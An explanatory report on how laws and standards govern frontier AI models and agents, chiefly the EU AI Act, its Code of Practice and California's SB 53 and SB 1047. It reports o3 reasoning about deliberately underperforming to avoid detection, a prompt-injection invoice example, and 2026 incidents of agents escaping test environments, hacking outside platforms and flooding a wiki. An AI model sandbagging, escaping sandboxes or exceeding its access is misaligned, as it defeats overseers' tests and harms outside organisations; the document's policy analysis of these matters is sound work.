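# Governance of frontier AI models and AI agents in standards and law: the main proposals and where Chinese and Western approaches converge

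## What frontier models and AI agents are, and how standards and laws govern them

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, executive orders, codes and technical standards that public authorities and standards bodies use to try to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models and from AI agents. Agents are systems that use such models to carry out tasks with little human direction. Most of this governance dates from after November 2023, when governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with a statute that the law firm Goodwin calls the first frontier safety legislation in the United States (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). By mid-2026, China, Singapore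 and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had all issued texts on agents.

These texts share much of their vocabulary. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared thirteen of them in a working paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). Backer argues that common words such as autonomy, oversight and accountability hide sharp differences in how the rules operate. Testing that claim requires precise definitions and attention to which texts are binding.

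### Models, systems and agents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing code and analysing images. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of data, then refine it for use. A model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

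A model is only one component of the system people use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. The distinction matters in law because some duties fall on the developer, which trains the model, and others on the deployer, which puts a system to use.

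An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Suppose the owner of a small firm wants to pay a plumber. A chatbot can draft a reply to the invoice, but the owner has to send it and make the transfer. An agent with access to the firm's email, files and bank account can search the mailbox for the invoice, compare the amount with the quotation in the files, order the payment and write to the plumber. Software around the model, called scaffolding, passes each result back to the model, which then generates the next step.

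The same model may power both products, but they differ in what the system can do without a person in between. Bengio and colleagues separate three features of the setting: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and which actions it has permission to take, including payments. In the plumber's case, a fraudster could hide an instruction in the invoice to use another account number, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A chatbot might respond with a misleading summary, but the agent could cost the firm money before anyone reads the invoice.

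### Misuse, deception and loss of control

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. It can happen even when the model does exactly what its user requests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, security analyses by AI companies indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real cyberattacks.

Deception is behaviour by which a model misleads its developers, users or overseers. The term describes outputs and their effects, and doesn't imply consciousness or feelings. In a 2025 experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead developers to remove those capabilities. The model's written reasoning included the option to "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection". Deliberate underperformance, which evaluators call sandbagging,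 undermines the tests that most safety rules rely on, because a regulator can't tell whether a model with a low score lacks the ability or has withheld it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. One warning sign evaluators look for is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and the UK AI Security Institute published results in 2025 on the tasks this requires. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other steps. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds two more warning signs, resistance to shutdown and the ability of agents to improve their own scaffolding, and recommends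 continuous monitoring of models with frontier hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The term "loss of control" has quickly entered law. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in California's statute, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice and companies' own policies, but the definitions differ. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) applies the term wherever people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. On its face, the European wording also covers a failure that engineers could fix within a day.

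California's statute, SB 53, takes a third approach. According to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report incidents that include loss of control causing death or bodily injury, though the statute does not define "loss of control". They must also report a model's deception of its developer if it subverts controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The statute exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, so the o3 result would not have to be reported.

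### Kinds of instrument

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can impose duties on private companies and set fines for breaching them. The EU's AI Act is a statute in this sense, although it is technically called a regulation, which means it applies directly in every member state.

A US president uses executive orders to direct federal agencies. An order can bind companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, required developers to report very large training runs.

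A code of practice sets out detailed measures that companies may promise to follow. The EU's code is voluntary, but the statute behind it is binding, so a developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Chinese authorities often make policy through "opinions", documents that set a direction and assign tasks to ministries and local governments, which may later issue binding rules based on them. An opinion normally carries no fines of its own, but Chinese companies would be unwise to ignore it because it indicates what regulators will want next.

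Standards are either technical standards, which specify how to build, connect or test a product, or management-system standards, which describe how an organisation should assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own work. ISO/IEC 42001:2023, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is a management-system standard, so a company can be certified under it without its model passing any particular safety test.

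Finally, guidance is advice from a public body, but it may still matter a good deal in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission states in its *General FAQ* on general-purpose models that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

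### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The most formal way for standards to gain legal effect is through a statute that refers to them. In the EU, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to have their experts draft a standard. It then checks the draft against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that meets such a "harmonised" standard has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove a breach. Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* reproduces the AI Act clause that creates this presumption and extends it to general-purpose models.

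The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* on AI standards that the standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems, and that codes of practice do not carry the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. International standards do not carry it automatically either. The Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the Act's quality-management duties, and requested a new standard instead.

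SB 53 gives standards legal force less directly. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks and how it incorporates national and international standards. It must also comply with that framework, so a commitment there to follow a voluntary standard becomes enforceable, even though the legislature named no standard. A state office may also designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as an alternative to California's rules. A developer that chooses to follow that document violates SB 53 if it fails to meet it.

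Contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. A ministry or bank buying an AI system can require certification under ISO/IEC 42001 as a condition of purchase. The seller must then comply, and the customer can refuse payment or claim damages if it doesn't. If enough large buyers require the same certificate, suppliers have little choice but to get it.

Standards can also matter in court. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful firms do, but it is not conclusive either way. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, an appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although few tug operators then supplied them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could follow every common practice in its industry and still lose if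 the whole industry had neglected an obvious precaution. It is unclear how far courts will apply this reasoning to AI agents.

### Compute thresholds

All of these instruments need some way to identify the models they cover. Legislators have turned to the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as one multiplication. They chose this measure because developers can't fully measure capability, the more natural test, until training is over, and because sandbagging can distort the result. Training compute also does fairly well on the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider under SB 53 when it reviews the definition of a frontier model: whether developers can tell before training that they fall under the law, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

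For many language models a short formula gives the amount:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with P in place of N, for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter helps process every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, using the total parameter count would overstate the compute.

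Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than two fifths of California's 10^26. The same model is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and an error of that size would not move the figure across either threshold. With the same number of parameters, the developer would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

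The compute used to train a model depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. One model in the Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters but took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

Which compute to count is partly a matter of choice. The Commission includes fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even discarded samples. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, it also excludes the compute that went into the parent. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability while its own compute total stays low.

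A larger gap is that training thresholds ignore the computation spent when a model is used. Many recent gains have come from letting models generate long chains of intermediate reasoning, or many candidate answers, before answering. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. The numbers are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that more computation during use can reduce the training needed. European rules partly close this gap, but only for models they already cover. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the code should take account of the software around a model and the computing power available during use. A model that stays below 10^25 FLOP is covered only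 if it shows the most advanced capabilities in some other way, or if the Commission designates it individually.

Better algorithms cause a different problem by reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Dangerous abilities can appear below a fixed threshold, while growing budgets push ordinary models above it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The AI Act obliges the European Commission to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but the Commission's text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

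Training compute is a more obviously flawed measure for agents, because it is the same whether a deployer puts the model behind a chat window or connects it to the firm's bank account. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient alone. That seems right, and it helps explain why governments have begun to write separate texts for agents.

### The main texts

| Text | Issuer | Date | Legal force |
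|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | 2024; amendments July 2026 | Binding |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's endorsement | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Guidelines on general-purpose AI models | European Commission | July 2025 | Not binding; basis for enforcement |
| SB 53 | California | September 2025; in effect January 2026 | Binding state law |
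| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 | Binding state law |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | In effect January 2026 | Binding |
| Executive order on AI | US President | June 2026 | Binds federal agencies |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies | 2023 | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | First version September 2024 | Voluntary |
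| Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents | Chinese authorities | 2026 | Policy opinion |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore | 2026 | Voluntary |
| Advisory on careful adoption of agentic AI services | Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies | By mid-2026 | Guidance |

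## The European Union's systemic-risk rules and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of the duties for these models concern documentation and copyright. A heavier set, which is the one that matters for frontier models, applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act states these heavier duties in a few paragraphs, and the forty-page Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail.

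### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to the firms that build on the model and their customers. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as these models improve, even though the compute threshold stays fixed.

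Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The criteria for designation include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a developer has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation is the Commission's main way to bring a highly capable distilled model into the category.

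A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise while the model is still in training. The developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, but the Commission decides.

### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from both developing and selling the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

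A breach can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can also be fined on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). Developers have released far more capable models since August 2025, so the extra year makes little difference for frontier models.

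Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Companies can find an answer to at least the first question in the Code.

### From safety framework to release decision

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter is only for the small number with systemic-risk models. The safety chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, organises the work as a cycle. A company writes a safety framework, then identifies and analyses each model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It must complete the full cycle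 before release, and between cycles it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of training compute.

The safety framework, the company's standing policy, sets out the risk levels at which the company will act, the safeguards it will need at each level, who is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. It must also include forecasts of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the framework at least once a year.

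Identification starts with four risks that every signatory must assess, however remote it thinks they are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which include making it much easier for malicious people to develop or acquire such weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

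The company must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples it has to consider include major accidents, concentration of power and animal welfare. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

Analysis means gathering outside evidence, testing the model, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the industry's accepted best practice. Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the company's scenarios and test the model under the expected conditions of use, including the same tools and scaffolding. A developer that plans to sell an agent therefore has to test its model as an agent. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for most of these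 tests. Independent outside testers must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than a model already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

The resulting risk estimate can be fairly imprecise. A company may give a probability distribution or just describe the risk as "moderate" or "critical".

The company must then decide whether the model's risk is acceptable. Suppose it has set three levels for cyber offence. At the first, a model can explain known software flaws. At the second, it can exploit them in a poorly defended network, and at the third it can break into a well-defended one without help. If tests place a new model at the second level, the company needs the safeguards that its framework assigns to that level. It must also allow a safety margin, in case the tests missed some ability or users find a way round the safeguards. If it cannot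 determine that the risk is acceptable, it must not release the model, or even develop it further, until it has taken measures that make the risk acceptable.

But the Code regulates how a company reaches its decision much more tightly than it regulates the decision itself. The company sets the risk levels. It must justify them, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, but no clause specifies how much risk the public should have to bear. The AI Office can dispute the justification, but it would have to rely mostly on evidence that the company produced.

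Safety measures, one of two groups of safeguards, change what the model does or who can use it. A company might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor inputs and outputs, or give vetted users access first. Samwald and colleagues also mention techniques for agents, such as model identifiers and special protocols for communication between agents, as optional examples.

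Companies must protect a model's weights (its parameters) from non-state attackers, whom the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks. They must defend against state hackers only if they expect such attacks, which the developer of a frontier model surely should. Defences must also cover insiders, among whom the Code includes AI models. Companies are to keep models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. A company need not secure a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

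### Loss of control and deception

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes they list include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and autonomous work on building or improving other AI models.

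The Code does not list deception as a separate mandatory risk, although deception is also part of harmful manipulation. The glossary defines it as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Its main example is a model that detects that it is being tested and underperforms. The definition therefore covers sandbagging like o3's, which falls outside California's reporting duty.

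The Code of Practice distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, which it calls the model's propensities. When companies look for sources of risk, they have to consider a list of propensities that includes misalignment with human intent, power-seeking, disregard for the law, collusion with other AI systems, and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as "to manipulate or deceive". Their evaluations must then measure propensities, among other things. Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities because a single successful attempt can prove that a model is able to do something, while a tendency may show up only over many runs and may disappear when the model can tell that it is being tested.

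Evaluators must minimise the risk that a model's deception spoils their results, for example by training the model further to bring out abilities it might otherwise withhold. After release, outside evaluators get access to the model's written reasoning, if it produces any. If that reasoning has become harder for people to read, the developer should tell the AI Office, because some safeguards depend on monitoring the reasoning.

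### Model reports and incident deadlines

A company records the whole process in a model report for the AI Office. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that judgement no longer hold. It includes all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model produced as well as its scores. It also covers reports from outside evaluators and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with a few exceptions.

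The AI Office must have the report by the time of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Unlike under a licensing system, officials may not see the full evidence until the day customers get the model, or up to three weeks later. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

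After release, and in principle before it, the company has to watch for serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model's involvement led | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
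| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period begins when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

A 2026 case shows the limits of these categories. Researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months, exchanging messages and writing about 18,000 posts. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged the incident, called it misalignment, and said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed such a standard,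 the Code, but concedes that a wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. Nobody died, and no measurable damage is known.

The Code partly covers such a case, because new evidence about a model's propensities can oblige a company to update its model report. But the duty depends on the company's own view of whether the evidence undermines its earlier reasoning, and the only deadline is a "reasonable amount of time". The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the wiki but declined to say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the reporting system worked.

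### Who signed, and what they gain

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The list does not include Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

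A company that does not sign the Code still has the same legal duties. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, because the AI Office can check them against measures it already knows. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. If the Commission fines a signatory, the Act requires it to consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

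This protection is limited, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It is also easier to check whether a company has signed the Code than what it does in its laboratories, so the Code's value depends on the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* similarly predicts that the first months of enforcement will determine whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

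### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has a range of increasingly strong powers. It can require documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself and demand the access it needs to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Companies can be fined for breaking the rules or defying the Office's requests.

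These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, amid security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported for Reuters that Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies.

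On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The lawyer Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

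The Commission then sharpened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said recalls were possible in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves.

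OpenAI and Anthropic have received the closest attention. Drawing on Euronews reporting, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. It isn't clear from public accounts whether these requests were separate from the August round. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has said, without naming companies, that the first requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

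The AI Office appears to have publicly used only its mildest enforcement power, and it may not be able to escalate much faster. In June 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, or about one for every company that received a request in August.

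In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit an incident report required by the AI Act. OpenAI is a full signatory of the Code. If such a prominent company can miss a report, the AI Office can hardly assume that it hears of every incident at other companies.

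### The dispute over models still in testing

Most of these incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover them at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of how far the law extends.

Their argument rests on Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. An agent's escape from a sandbox into another company's servers hardly fits that definition. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has a broader doubt. Soares reports that he describes the Act as product legislation, built on the idea of placing something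 on the market, and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

The Commission replied to Soares that developers' duties apply "from the start of [the model's] large pre-training run until its retirement". Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training. The Code's signatories have also recognised that they should manage risk before release. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act, so a company that contested a fine could rely on the exclusion in Article 2 even if it had signed the Code.

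The Commission's reading looks stronger for a model that the developer later releases than for a research model that never leaves the company, because what happened in testing is part of the evidence the developer needs to assess a released model's risks. Only the EU's courts can settle the matter. Even if the Commission wins, its harshest measures will be of limited use here, because it can't recall a model that isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and is now using another. He suggests that regulators spell out preventive measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

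Benifei, by contrast, considers the legal powers sufficient and wants more political backing, money and expertise for the AI Office. On 9 October, Virkkunen also called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, as reported in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The rules may prove adequate for developers of frontier models, but many of the companies that will build and use agents do not develop such models.

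### How the Act reaches agents

Several of the AI Act's rules apply to agents, although legislators did not write it with agents in mind. Its definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy, which plainly covers agents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions agents among the products in which companies use general-purpose models.

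The systemic-risk rules apply to agents through the models they run on. OpenAI, for example, must consider what its models might do with tools, memory and an internet connection. A start-up that builds an agent on an OpenAI model has no obligations under these rules unless it modifies the model so heavily that it counts as a developer itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines indicate that this happens when the modification takes more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

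This leaves a gap in the case of the plumber's invoice. Suppose a small software company sells the agent, and a fraudster's hidden instruction diverts the payment. The model's developer has to address large-scale harm, which doesn't include one lost payment, and the software company has no duties under Article 55. Thousands of such losses might add up to a systemic risk, but the developer would first have to find out about them, and the evidence would be scattered among its customers' customers.

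The Act's rules on high-risk systems could fill part of the gap. They apply to AI in listed areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. The company that offers a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in logging, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it. For an agent that screens job applications, these duties are much more concrete than anything in the Code.

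However, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent has no single purpose. The plumber's customer could use the same product to pay invoices in the morning and to reject job applicants in the afternoon. The Act therefore places the provider's legal duties on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This is logical, but the owner of a small firm could take on a long list of engineering duties by typing a new instruction. Few owners will know they have these duties, and even fewer will be able to meet them.

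The question is theoretical for now because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. Systems in the listed areas now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment did not change the dates for the rules on systemic-risk models. It also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising finished systems, including exclusive competence over certain systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, as NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* explains. This should help the Office supervise agents that large technology companies build into their own services.

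National authorities will be largely responsible for enforcing the high-risk rules, and many governments are behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to 高, who cites a European Parliament briefing.

A disclosure duty already applies to many agents. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that writes to a plumber, for example, should say that it is AI.

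### The unfinished standards

Technical standards were supposed to specify how companies could meet the high-risk rules. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run together, is responsible for writing them. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and expected them in 2025, but the committee missed that date. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that in September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed delaying the Act and insisted that the standards had to be ready. Two months later the Commission proposed the postponement, in large part because the standards were not ready.

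In October 2025, JTC 21 released its draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment. It was the first of the standards planned for the Act to reach that stage. The Commission still describes the set as in preparation.

The planned standards concern high-risk systems, so they won't replace the Code for frontier models. The Commission's request for them didn't single out agents either. A standard on human oversight will have to work both for a medical device that produces one recommendation at a time and for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. Requiring a person to approve each action would remove most of the reason to use an agent.

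## Frontier-model laws in California, New York and South Korea

California's first attempt at a frontier-model law was much stricter than its current one. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish how they address such risks and to follow the practices they publish. New York then rewrote its own law to match, and South Korea imposed safety duties at the same training-compute threshold as California's.

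### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against hackers and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer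 could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

For a violation that caused injury or property damage, or that threatened public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $1 billion on training compute would have risked a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

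Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and that the state had a role to play, but he objected to the bill's method. He wrote that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

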